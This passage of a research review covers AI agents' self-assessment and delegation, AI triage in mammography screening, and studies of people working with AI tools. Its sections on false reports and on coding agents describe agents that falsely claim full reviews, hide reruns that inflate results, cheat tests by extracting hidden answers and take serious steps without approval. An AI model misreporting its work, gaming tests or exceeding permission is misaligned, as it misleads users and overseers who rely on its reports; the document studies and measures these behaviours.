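The set-up encouraged this somewhat, because the agents' workspace contained specialist models and some prompts named the one that matched the task. But almost all of the agents whose prompts didn't mention AstroSage also used it. In another version, agents built on a Qwen3.5 model and on Step-3.7-Flash could check the accuracy of their answers at any time, but their scores on this task hardly improved.

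People in the 2022 study made the opposite mistake and delegated too little. Neither they nor these agents followed the exact rule, which requires comparing both parties' chances of success on the given task. Wiedmann and colleagues suggest that the agents assumed a specialist must be better or never tried answering the questions themselves. A trial on ten questions would have shown a gap of almost 30 points.

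### False reports of finished work

When an agent finishes, the person usually reads a short report of what it did. The report can be wrong because the agent misjudged its work, as the reviewers of failed patches did. It can also contradict what the agent's record plainly shows.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on graphics chips to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently developed. Neither model had seen the human method. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Fable 5's achieved no real improvement.

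Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both suggested in their write-ups that they had succeeded. Each had rerun nearly identical experiments until one scored better by chance, and the transcripts show that both recognised this would inflate their results. Fable 5 mentioned the reruns only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol left them out. Both agents already knew about the problem, so better self-knowledge wouldn't have fixed their reports. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the human method in training, scored higher by partly rebuilding that method, but didn't disclose that it had done so.

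*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) measured how often agents make false reports. The researchers asked agents to review collections of files, such as a company's billing software or a set of mathematical proofs, and report what they had covered. Every collection was small enough for the model to take in at once. The researchers then checked each report against the record of what the agent had opened. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line unique to it. The table gives the share of all runs for the eight commercial models, from results published in September 2026.

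| Model | Opened every file | Admitted a gap | Didn't mention the gap | Falsely claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 13% | 14% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 18% | 8% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
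| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 15% | 30% | 55% |

Gemini's figures come from only 40 runs, because it refused to do three of the five reviews. Four open-weight models behaved much like the rest. Across all 12 models, in 80% of the incomplete reviews, the model either claimed the review was complete or didn't mention the gap.

Smyth and colleagues planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed 58% of the defects, while agents that opened every file missed 32%. Agents opened more files when told to share the work with helper agents, but when their reviews were still incomplete, they failed to disclose it 83% to 100% of the time.

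These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use. Smyth and colleagues designed large, complicated collections because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They also developed the reviews mainly by trying them on Claude Opus, which may have put Claude models at a disadvantage. The figures don't include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, the leading models of November 2026.

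Yang, He and colleagues (2026) examined 435 reports from real sessions between developers and coding agents in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, which is the better guide for everyday work. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of the reports, but don't break this figure down by model. Most reports contain several claims, and the published detection rates imply that about a fifth of the individual claims were false or unsupported.

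In a separate set of cases, where developers had objected and the agent had backed down, 69% of the claims overstated what the work had achieved. One agent reported "Done" after merging some changes and passing 225 tests, but it had uploaded the result to the wrong place. Fixing such a problem took a median of about six minutes of the agent's time and three more messages from the developer.

Smyth and colleagues suspect that training rewards reports that make the work look successful, since a grader who reads only the report may mark down an admission of failure. They did not test this. OpenAI had earlier trained models to admit failure on impossible tasks, but the three GPT-5.6 models still gave misleading reports on 94% of the reviews they did not complete.

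Checking the record works better than asking the agent to be careful. When Wiedmann and colleagues told agents to verify their answers, the share that compared them with any reference results rose only from 19% to 22%. That share roughly tripled when the agents had a tool for this. Yang and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra compare each claim in a report with the record of the work, using a list of common kinds of false claim. It caught 87% of the false claims, compared with 60% when they only asked whether it could find any.

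### From coding to other work

Nearly all of this evidence comes from software, where researchers can use automatic tests to check whether an agent correctly predicted its success. But these tests can miss errors they don't cover, as the misplaced upload shows, and an agent can sometimes pass them without doing the task. When the evaluation group METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model's score depended heavily on how METR counted attempts to cheat, such as extracting hidden code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by this model than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

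High scores on benchmarks also don't guarantee good work elsewhere. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out that benchmarks of AI research cover narrow tasks with checkable results. Epoch AI tested models on 11 tasks from its own staff's work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, not even the two that lead its general index of ability. These tests measured the quality of the work, not whether the agents could have predicted it.

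The success rates in the forecasting studies are already out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, 2026) describes fast progress in public models up to November. Progress alone could make agents look better calibrated. An agent that always forecasts 75% would become perfectly calibrated once it succeeded 75% of the time, without learning which tasks it will fail. New studies should therefore report discrimination (how well forecasts separate successes from failures) as well as overconfidence.

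Agents could forecast better or worse on the analyst's tasks than on the software tasks in these benchmarks. Routine office work may be easier, which would reduce overconfidence. But a coding agent can run its program and see an error message, while an agent that writes a letter refusing a claim gets no such signal before the client replies.

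## Clinical studies of AI that passes uncertain cases to doctors

Breast screening, unlike an insurance analyst's letters, provides feedback on whether a judgment was right. A biopsy shows whether a suspicious scan was cancer, and cancer registries later record the cancers that screening missed. Researchers have therefore been able to test AI-led delegation on real professional work, with several hundred thousand patients.

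In many European screening programmes, two radiologists read every mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. They can discuss a doubtful scan with colleagues, and the clinic calls the woman back for more tests if it still looks suspicious. Only about six women in 1,000 turn out to have cancer, so radiologists, who are in short supply, spend most of their time on healthy scans. If an AI scores each scan for signs of cancer, radiologists can spend less time on scans with low scores and concentrate on the uncertain or suspicious ones.

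In the strictest version, the AI alone decides clear scans, and no radiologist sees them. The studies below tested that version only in simulations. In the two large field studies, at least one radiologist looked at every scan, so the AI affected only how much human attention each scan got.

### Simulations on past scans

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated the strict version on old German scans. Their AI gave each scan a score from 0 to 1, and they set two thresholds. The AI cleared scans below the lower threshold, flagged scans above the upper one as suspicious, and passed the rest to a radiologist. For the scans it passed on, they used the radiologist's original decision from the records. They tested this on 2,793 cancers and about 80,000 healthy scans from two sites that were not in the AI's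 training data.

| Who decides | Cancers caught (sensitivity) | Healthy scans cleared (specificity) |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| AI where confident, radiologist elsewhere | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone was worse than the average radiologist on both measures. The combination did better than either the AI or the average radiologist alone. A random division of the scans could not be expected to do this, so the gain must have come from choosing the right scans for the AI to decide. The combination also correctly cleared 63% of scans without a radiologist.

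The study was a simulation, and it assumed that radiologists would accept every verdict the AI was confident about. Radiologists had found all of the cancers at the time, so the test can't show what the AI would do with cancers that both readers missed. Vara, which developed the AI, funded the study.

In this method, the radiologist always gets the scans with middling scores. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2023, instead learns from past cases which scores to pass on. It works in four steps:

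1. The developer collects past cases, each with the AI's score, the doctor's decision and the true outcome.
2. For each range of scores, CoDoC estimates how often the AI was right and how often the doctor was.
3. It marks the ranges in which the doctor did better.
4. When a new case arrives, it looks up the AI's score. If the score is in one of the doctor's ranges, the doctor decides, and otherwise the AI's verdict stands.

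If the AI was right about 60% of past cases with scores between 0.4 and 0.6, and doctors were right about 80%, CoDoC would pass new cases with those scores to a doctor. If doctors had been right only 55% of the time, CoDoC would leave those cases to the AI, despite the AI's uncertainty. Learning to defer relies on the same comparison, but CoDoC uses only the score. It can't distinguish between two scans that both score 0.5, even if doctors find one easy and the other nearly impossible.

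*CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist for liver fibrosis staging* combines an AI with radiologists to grade liver scarring. Radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage, and the AI was better at early scarring. The combined system cut the number of scans that needed a radiologist by 74% to 92%. The number of cases a doctor receives also depends on how well the system measures its uncertainty. *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis* (Liu, Gallego and Barbieri, 2022) added an uncertainty estimate to a system that looks for fluid around the lungs. The system then referred 36% of patients to doctors instead of 69%, with the same accuracy score.

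### Field studies in Germany and Sweden

The German study, PRAIM, tested a later version of Vara's software at 12 screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports results for 461,818 women and 119 radiologists. The AI tagged more than half of the scans as normal, and the radiologists could see the tags. It also had a "safety net" for the most suspicious 1.5% of scans. If a radiologist judged one of these normal, the software showed an alert, marked the suspicious area and prompted them to look again.

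Radiologists chose, scan by scan, whether to use the software. Some used it to read the scans it had tagged as normal, then switched to their usual program for the others, partly because that program had better tools for examining a difficult scan. This left the comparison group with more of the suspicious scans. When the researchers learned of this, they changed their analysis to give more weight to cases that were about equally likely to be in either group. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the other group. After it, the figures were 6.7 and 5.7. The result held up under several other methods of analysis, but it depends on a correction that the researchers had not planned, and some of the researchers work for Vara.

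The Swedish trial, MASAI, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 105,934 women to two groups. Public bodies and the Swedish Cancer Society funded it. In one group, an AI called Transpara scored each scan from 1 to 10 (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*). One radiologist read each scan that scored below 10, and two read each of the others, about 7% of the total. Radiologists could see the scores. If a scan scored 8 or above, they could also turn on marks showing suspicious areas after first looking at it without them. In the other group, two radiologists read every scan without AI.

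| | Germany, AI | Germany, no AI | Sweden, AI | Sweden, no AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 260,739 | 201,079 | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 | 6.7 | 5.7 | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Women called back per 1,000 | 37.4 | 38.3 | 20.9 | 19.4 |
| False alarms per 1,000 | 30.7 | 32.6 | 14.6 | 14.5 |

The German rates are the corrected ones. In both countries, clinics using AI found more cancers without a clear increase in false alarms. The Swedish radiologists also did 44% fewer readings (61,248 compared with 109,692). The German study didn't measure how much work AI saved in total, but radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged as normal and 67 seconds on others.

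Some cancers would never cause harm, so finding more cancers doesn't necessarily help patients. In Germany, the clearest increase was in cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000, while the smaller rise in invasive cancers could be due to chance. The Swedish result is more encouraging because 53 of the 76 additional cancers were invasive, and most of those were small and had not reached the lymph nodes.

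A better test is the number of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, or 82 women compared with 93. The trial mainly aimed to show that AI would not raise the rate by more than 20%, and it succeeded, since the margin of error runs from a 35% fall to an 18% rise. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* reports a 12% reduction, but a difference of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41).

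Gommers and colleagues also report that sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%. They count the cancers found at screening as a share of those plus the interval cancers:

$$\frac{338}{338+82} = 80.5\% \qquad \frac{262}{262+93} = 73.8\%$$

The denominators of the two sensitivity figures are 420 and 355 cancers. Random assignment should have given the two groups about the same number, and a gap of 65 is larger than chance would usually produce. Some of the additional cancers would probably have been found at a later screening, so the AI brought their diagnosis forward. Others might never have caused any trouble. Both kinds raise the sensitivity figure, but only finding the first kind earlier can help the patient. Results from the next round of screening should help show how many there were of each.

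### Dividing the work and reading the scans

In these studies, the AI both directed radiologists' attention to certain scans and helped them read those scans. A hospital could get the help with reading without dividing the work between the AI and radiologists. For example, *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier Swedish study that added an AI to the usual two radiologists, who could not see its results. The three readers did better than the two radiologists alone, although the AI took over none of the radiologists' work.

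*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested a Google system on 115,973 British mammograms and counted cancers that appeared up to 39 months later. The AI caught 54% of them, compared with 44% for the first radiologist, but raised slightly more false alarms. Both percentages are lower than in the German simulation because they include cancers that nobody found at screening. A hospital could improve its results just by replacing one reader with an AI this good, so better results don't prove that the AI can identify which scans to pass to doctors.

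In Germany, most of the additional cancers seem to have come from the safety net. Radiologists changed their minds after 1,077 alerts, and 204 of the women involved had cancer. That is about 0.8 per 1,000 women screened with AI, compared with an overall gain of 1.0 per 1,000. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, and the other radiologist might have caught some of the 204. But the safety net is a form of advice, since the radiologist judges the scan first and then decides whether to accept the alert.

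The tags for normal scans are closer to delegation. Radiologists using the software called back 1,905 women whose scans the AI had tagged as normal, and only 20 of them had cancer. Eisemann and colleagues therefore calculated what would have happened if nobody had read the tagged scans. Detection would still have been 16.7% higher than without AI, compared with 17.6% in the actual study, and clinics would have called back 15% fewer women than without AI. This is good evidence that the AI can choose which scans to handle alone, but it isn't conclusive, because any cancers the radiologists also missed on those scans will only show up in later years.

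In Sweden, the AI's scores also separated the scans well. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) breaks down the first 40,000 or so women in the AI group by score.

| AI score | Women | Cancers found | Scans read per cancer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–7 | 30,464 | 6 | about 5,100 |
| 8–9 | 6,351 | 30 | 212 |
| 10 | 2,875 | 208 | 14 |

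The scans that got a second reader contained 85% of the cancers found, compared with about 7% expected in a random selection of the same size. Radiologists knew the scores and might have looked less carefully at low-scoring scans, which would exaggerate the contrast. But Lång and colleagues cite earlier studies of the same AI in which 87% to 90% of the cancers found at screening had a score of 10, so less careful reading probably explains little of the contrast.

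Radiologists still had to sort through the scans that scored 10, since 13 out of 14 of those women had no cancer. The AI marked the top 490 scans as extra high risk, and radiologists were told to call these women back unless the alarm was obviously false. They called back only 189, of whom 136 had cancer. Following the AI every time would have meant calling back another 301 women. For a disease this rare, the AI can confidently rule out cancer in far more scans than it can confidently detect it.

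Dividing the work probably can't explain why the Swedish clinics found more cancers. Lång and colleagues cite a review in which two readers found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than one reader. Removing the second reader from over 90% of scans should, if anything, have led to a few more missed cancers. The AI's scores and marks must have more than made up for that. So the division of work accounts for most of the 44% saving in reading, and the AI's help with reading accounts for most of the rise in detection. A trial in which the AI assigned the scans but radiologists never saw its scores or marks would separate the two effects.

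### When radiologists see the AI's opinion

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) studied how radiologists use an AI's opinion. They paid 227 radiologists to judge chest X-rays from past patients. The radiologists saw some X-rays alone, some with an AI's probabilities for various conditions, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both.

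The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, yet seeing its predictions didn't improve their accuracy on average. Seeing the clinical history did improve it, so the radiologists had useful information that the AI lacked. Their estimates moved towards the AI's predictions, so they weren't ignoring it. The predictions made the radiologists more accurate when the AI was confident and less accurate when it was uncertain.

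Agarwal and colleagues trace this to two mistakes. Radiologists gave the AI's prediction too little weight compared with their own judgement, and they treated the two as independent when both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose half of a group of patients have pneumonia. A radiologist sees a shadow on one patient's X-ray and puts the chance at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1, and the AI gives the same figure. If the two estimates were independent, she could multiply the odds to get 16 to 1, or 94%. But if both rest on the same shadow, the AI's estimate adds no information and the chance is still 80%.

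A radiologist who gives the AI's prediction too little weight still does no worse than she would without it, because she revises her judgement in the right direction. She can do worse if she treats the AI's judgement and her own as independent. Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to assign each case, using the AI's prediction, the radiologists' measured accuracy and the cost of their time. They found that most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without AI. Far more would go to radiologists with AI if radiologists combined its predictions with their own information correctly. The researchers used the combined opinion of five specialists as the correct diagnosis, since most of the conditions have no definitive test.

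The Swedish radiologists could also see the AI's scores, and they found more cancers. One reason may be that the AI showed them where to look, which is easier to use than a probability. Another may be that they worked with it for months and learned the results when they called women back. The increase in detection was 20% in the first analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning, though the difference could also be chance.

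An AI may be more dangerous when it misses a problem than when it raises a false alarm. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study from July 2026 in which ten readers judged 60 mammograms, first alone and then with AI. On the cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%. When the AI marked a healthy scan as suspicious, the readers made fewer false alarms than they had without it. The researchers deliberately included many scans that the AI got wrong, so the fall is a poor guide to how many cancers a clinic would miss. But it suggests that a radiologist who knows the AI's opinion is a weak safeguard when the AI wrongly clears a scan.

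### Responsibility for scans that nobody reads closely

Lång and colleagues left the final decision to radiologists partly because the law on AI that works alone is unsettled. *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI* (2026) argues that software for sorting scans can't relieve a doctor of responsibility for what she misses, and that doctors have no legal duty to follow an AI just because it is more accurate on average.

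The radiologist is answerable for scans that the system encourages her to read quickly. In Germany, the median reading time for a scan tagged as normal was 16 seconds. In Sweden, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,100 scans with scores of 1 to 7. At the 50 scans an hour that Lång and colleagues assume, that is roughly 100 hours of reading for each cancer. Few people could stay alert under those conditions, so it seems unfair to treat a missed cancer as an ordinary lapse of attention.

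Setting the threshold is the more important decision, and it happens before any radiologist sees a scan. In the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, a lower, more cautious threshold let the AI clear 45% of scans, and the AI and radiologist together caught 89.6% of the cancers. With a higher threshold, the AI cleared 74% of scans and together they caught 86.8%, slightly less than a radiologist alone. A hospital that chooses the higher threshold saves more time but accepts more missed cancers, so it should share the responsibility with the developer that recommends the setting.

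The hospital also has to keep checking that the threshold still works. When Google's system ran at 12 British sites, its scores were distributed differently from those in the earlier data, and the threshold needed adjusting. A radiologist reading scans one at a time would be unlikely to notice such a change.

### From scans to other work

*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in medicine, finds the strongest evidence of benefit in breast screening and colonoscopy, where the AI looks for abnormalities in images. It considers open-ended diagnosis separately because doctors must draw on many kinds of information to decide what is wrong and what to do about it. Most knowledge work is more like open-ended diagnosis than screening.

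An insurer has some work that resembles screening. Thousands of claims arrive in the same format, few are fraudulent, and an investigator can often establish which ones. An AI could score them, clear the safest and pass the rest to staff. This method would be much harder to apply to the analyst's letters refusing claims. She writes fewer of them, each is different, and two good managers might disagree about whether a letter succeeded. The insurer would therefore have no large set of right and wrong answers to help it learn which letters she should write herself.

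Even with the claims, the insurer would need a way to find the fraud that the AI missed. Hospitals usually learn of a missed cancer because the disease becomes apparent later and a registry records it. A fraudulent claim that the AI clears may never be discovered, so the AI's record would look excellent even if it missed a lot of fraud. The insurer could have investigators fully examine a random sample of cleared claims without telling them the AI's score. If fraud is as rare as breast cancer, a sample of 1,000 might contain one case or none, so the insurer would need to examine many thousands of claims to estimate how much fraud the AI misses.

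## Studies of people doing knowledge work with AI tools

An insurer that lets an AI clear claims can investigate a sample of them to find out what the AI missed. An analyst who has an AI draft her letters usually has no such check. She chooses what to hand over, explains what she wants, and decides whether the result is good enough. Experiments can measure how much using AI helps or hurts this kind of work. Observation and usage records show what people hand over and how they treat the result, but not what would have happened otherwise. Surveys show what people believe and want.

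### Small tasks and the cost of asking

In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested whether people know when handing a task to AI is worth the trouble. They ran three preregistered studies with 2,691 people in the United States. The 24 tasks included adding 27 and 56, finding a spelling mistake and writing a thank-you message. Each kind of task had an easier and a harder version, and a person could do any of them alone in under five minutes. The AI was GPT-4o, in a chat box on the same page.

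In one study, some participants predicted how much time and mental effort a set of tasks would take. The researchers randomly assigned other participants to do the tasks alone or with an AI tool.

| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Time alone | 99.0 s | 93.7 s |
| Time with AI | 43.3 s | 86.2 s |
| Time saved | 55.7 s | 7.5 s |
| Effort alone (1–7) | 2.66 | 2.36 |
| Effort with AI (1–7) | 1.76 | 1.74 |

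People predicted their unaided time well, but working with the AI took twice as long as they expected. Almost all of that time was their own work, with about 49 seconds spent writing prompts and 38 reading replies. So they mainly underestimated how long asking the AI would take. The 2022 experiments left this out because workers could hand over a picture with one click.

The measured saving of 7.5 seconds could be due to chance. On the easier versions of the tasks, people took 70 seconds with the AI and 60 without it. If participants did equal numbers of easier and harder tasks, the averages imply that the AI saved about 25 seconds on the harder ones. In that case, people would have saved the most time by delegating only the harder tasks.

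Yu and colleagues call it inefficient to use AI on such tasks, which seems slightly too harsh. Using the AI reduced mental effort by 0.62 points on the seven-point scale, though people expected a reduction of 0.90. A person may prefer to spend ten extra seconds to avoid doing a sum. In another study, people who chose to use the AI reported slightly more effort than those who worked alone, but they may have chosen it because they found the task hard.

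In that study, 498 participants could decide for each task whether to use the AI. They used it on 47% of tasks, while a separate group had said they would prefer to use it on 33%. On the easier versions, the figures were 38% and 20%. The separate group stated a preference rather than a forecast, so the gap isn't conclusive evidence that people misjudge their own habits. The researchers also counted a single prompt as AI use, even if the participant was just curious or wanted to check an answer.

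The last study tested whether experience corrects the mistake. Participants who had just done two tasks with the AI chose to use it for 44.5% of their next two tasks, compared with 27.7% for those who had done the first two alone. They were also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster, even though it was.

Participants who had worked alone used the AI about as often as a control group that had done no tasks, so the difference came from using the AI. But the study lasted only a few minutes, and the effect could be habit. People who have just used AI also know only how long the task took with it, so they have learned nothing new about how fast they would have been without it.

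### Experienced developers

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, found a larger misjudgement among people doing work they knew well. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The programmers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then determined whether they could use AI on each task. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI agent, and Claude models among the best available in early 2025.

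Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they could use AI, with a margin of error from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut it by 20%. Specialists in economics and machine learning were further off, predicting savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

On tasks where AI was allowed, the developers could use it for all, part or none of the work. Someone who always knew when AI would save time could hardly be slower with that choice than without it. On average, then, these developers seem to have used AI for work they would have finished sooner without it. Some may have used it more than usual because they were in a study of AI, or because it made the work less tiring.

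Becker and colleagues warn that the slowdown may not apply to other settings or later models. It probably no longer holds. METR, which ran the trial, started another in August 2025 with newer tools (METR, 2026). Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less. Either result could be due to chance, since the margins of error run from 38% less time to 9% more for the original developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

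METR considers these figures unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% said they had kept some tasks out of the study to avoid having to do them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it. Another completed none of the tasks for which AI was forbidden. Pay had also fallen from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged more people from taking part. The missing tasks are probably the ones where AI helps most, so the real time saving is likely to be larger than METR measured.

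The same data can help show whether developers know which tasks AI will speed up. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% on all tasks. If that difference is real, their forecasts were somewhat useful for choosing which tasks to hand over, even though the forecasts in the first trial were far too optimistic overall. But METR's margins of error span more than 20 percentage points, so a six-point difference is weak evidence.

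METR's later pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), gave every participant AI, which avoided the problem of people refusing to work without it. Participants had eight hours to make a model-training program run faster, using either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. Those with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to reach the result that the others reached in eight. This suggests that what people can do with AI is improving rapidly, at least on this one task. The pilot can't show how much time either model saves compared with working without AI, or whether people can judge that saving accurately.

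### Why self-reports are weak evidence

The developers in the 2025 trial recorded their own working times, and those records are easier to trust than their estimates of how much time AI had saved. A developer can record how long a task took by watching the clock. To estimate the saving, she has to know how long the same task would take both with and without AI, but she does each task only once. Agents have since made working times harder to record, too. Some developers told METR that they worked on something else while an agent ran and weren't sure how to count the time.

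Workers who correctly believe that AI helps them can still badly misjudge how much. For example, the people who did better on logic tests with ChatGPT overrated their results.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and managers, between February and April 2026. The median respondent estimated that AI made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, but METR says there are reasons to doubt the size of the gain. Given the 2025 trial, it would be unwise to treat such estimates as measurements.

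METR asked about value because measuring speed can be misleading when AI changes which tasks people choose to do. Suppose the insurance analyst uses AI to build an interactive chart of claim delays in one hour, when it would have taken her ten hours by hand. If the chart is worth only as much to the company as two hours of her usual work, she has worked ten times as fast but doubled the value of that hour, and she could honestly report either figure.

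### Making advertisements with an agent

Field experiments can measure what happens to the finished work instead of relying on workers' opinions. In *Collaborating with AI Agents*, 2,234 people spent 40 minutes making advertisements for a think tank's annual report. The researchers randomly paired each person with another participant or with an AI agent built on GPT-4o. The agent could chat, write and edit text, and choose or generate pictures, but it couldn't submit an advertisement.

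People paired with an AI produced 50% more advertisements per worker than people paired with another person. But two people together still produced about a third more in total than one person with an AI. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment can't show how much the AI added to what one person would have made.

Independent raters scored text from people working with AI 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale than text from human pairs, but scored their images 0.14 points lower. The advertisements made with AI were also more alike. Someone approving advertisements one at a time would have trouble noticing the similarity, but it might matter to a company that commissioned a hundred.

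The researchers measured delegation as the share of the text that the partner wrote. It was 58% with an AI partner and, by construction, 50% in human pairs. People who left more of the text to the AI had better text, though not better images. This is only a correlation, because the researchers didn't assign people to delegate more or less. The measure may also include text that the AI wrote on its own initiative rather than because its partner chose to delegate it, since the software prompted the AI every ten seconds to decide whether to act.

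People may have adjusted how much they delegated based on the quality of the work they saw. After a participant praised the AI's work, the AI's share of the text rose by 6.6 percentage points within the next few minutes, which did not happen in human pairs. Giving a partner more of the work it has just done well is a reasonable way to delegate without knowing its abilities in advance. But it depends on recognising good work, which is easier to do at a glance with advertising copy than with a contract summary.

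The researchers then ran about 2,000 of the ads on the social media platform X, where users saw them almost five million times. The ads made with AI did about as well as those made by human pairs in click rate, cost per click and time spent reading the report. An extra point of text quality was associated with about 3.5% more clicks, so the improvement raters saw in the text, a third of a point, would add only about 1%.

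### Watching professionals delegate

The advertising experiment recorded every edit and message but couldn't show what people understood of the work they approved. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* studied 20 data scientists, software engineers, product managers and designers at a large technology company, who thought aloud as they worked with an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each had 30 minutes to build a model that predicts which employees will leave. The company had given job applicants several days for the same task.

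The data contained no record of who had left, as stated in the instructions, so participants had to invent a stand-in. The agent tended to go wrong at this step. For example, it might label everyone who works late and attends few meetings as likely to leave, then build a model that uses late work and meetings to predict that label. The model would appear extremely accurate because it only recovers the agent's own definition, but it would reveal nothing about who will actually leave.

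Fifteen participants each produced a model, and 11 of those models had this flaw. None of the 11 people noticed. Some had asked the agent to check its own work or had several agents criticise each other, but this didn't reveal the problem.

Participants who left more to the agent finished more of the task but understood less of the result. The seven who understood their work best completed 30% of the task on average, compared with 76% for the other 11 whose understanding the researchers could score. Two designers finished everything but couldn't explain how their models worked. One data scientist understood everything but completed only an eighth of the task. Participants had 30 minutes, and some might have both finished the task and understood the result if they'd had several days.

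The paper's abstract also states that people who delegated more were more likely to produce invalid work, but the evidence for this is weaker. People who let the agent do the building averaged 52% for validity, and people who steered it themselves averaged 62%. The gap in validity between participants with high and low understanding was similar and could easily have been chance. The study had few participants, all from one company, so it is better evidence of how delegation goes wrong than of how often it does.

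It also gives another reason to distrust self-reports. Participants rated on a five-point scale how closely they usually stay involved when working with an agent, and the researchers rated what they actually did. The 12 participants with less data-science experience overstated their involvement by about a point on average, and none understated it. The eight with more experience were about right on average. Some of the gap may be due to the unfamiliar task, since participants' own ratings referred to their normal work.

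Participants also reviewed a flawed analysis without AI. Most of the faults visible in the text were caught by more than half of them, but nobody noticed that one paragraph interpreted a negative correlation when the numbers showed almost no correlation. Finding that fault required comparing the claim with the evidence rather than checking that the text made sense. When an agent writes fluently, the errors that remain are therefore the kind its user is least likely to catch.

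### Usage records and work records

Usage records can show how people delegate over months of ordinary work, which laboratory studies can't, but they seldom reveal whether a task went to the right party. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis of its coding agent, Claude Code, in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August. The increase alone doesn't show whether users learned what the agent does well, the agent improved, or delegating became a habit.

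Mittal and colleagues searched 163,487 Reddit posts and found 4,367 that described an AI agent handling a task in a way its user hadn't wanted. Some agents went beyond the request, took serious steps without approval, claimed to have done things they hadn't, or kept running without making progress. The number of posts is a poor measure of how common these failures are, since people tend to post about unusual or infuriating experiences.

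They therefore described such failures to 73 experienced users and asked how serious and how noticeable each would be. The failures users considered most serious were also the ones they thought hardest to notice. People who had experienced a failure rated it as easier to notice than people who hadn't. Experience may help people notice failures, but the comparison is biased because someone who has missed a failure will believe she never had it. Either way, users who step in only when they see something wrong are likely to miss some of the most serious failures.

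When programmers use AI agents, some of the checking falls to the colleagues who review their code. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used company records of 300 million work events, including code changes and calendar entries, to compare 718 firms that adopted AI tools at different times. Both coding assistants and agents made programmers more productive at writing code, but the output of finished software rose less. With agents, colleagues took longer to review each change, wrote more comments and sent a larger share back for revision.

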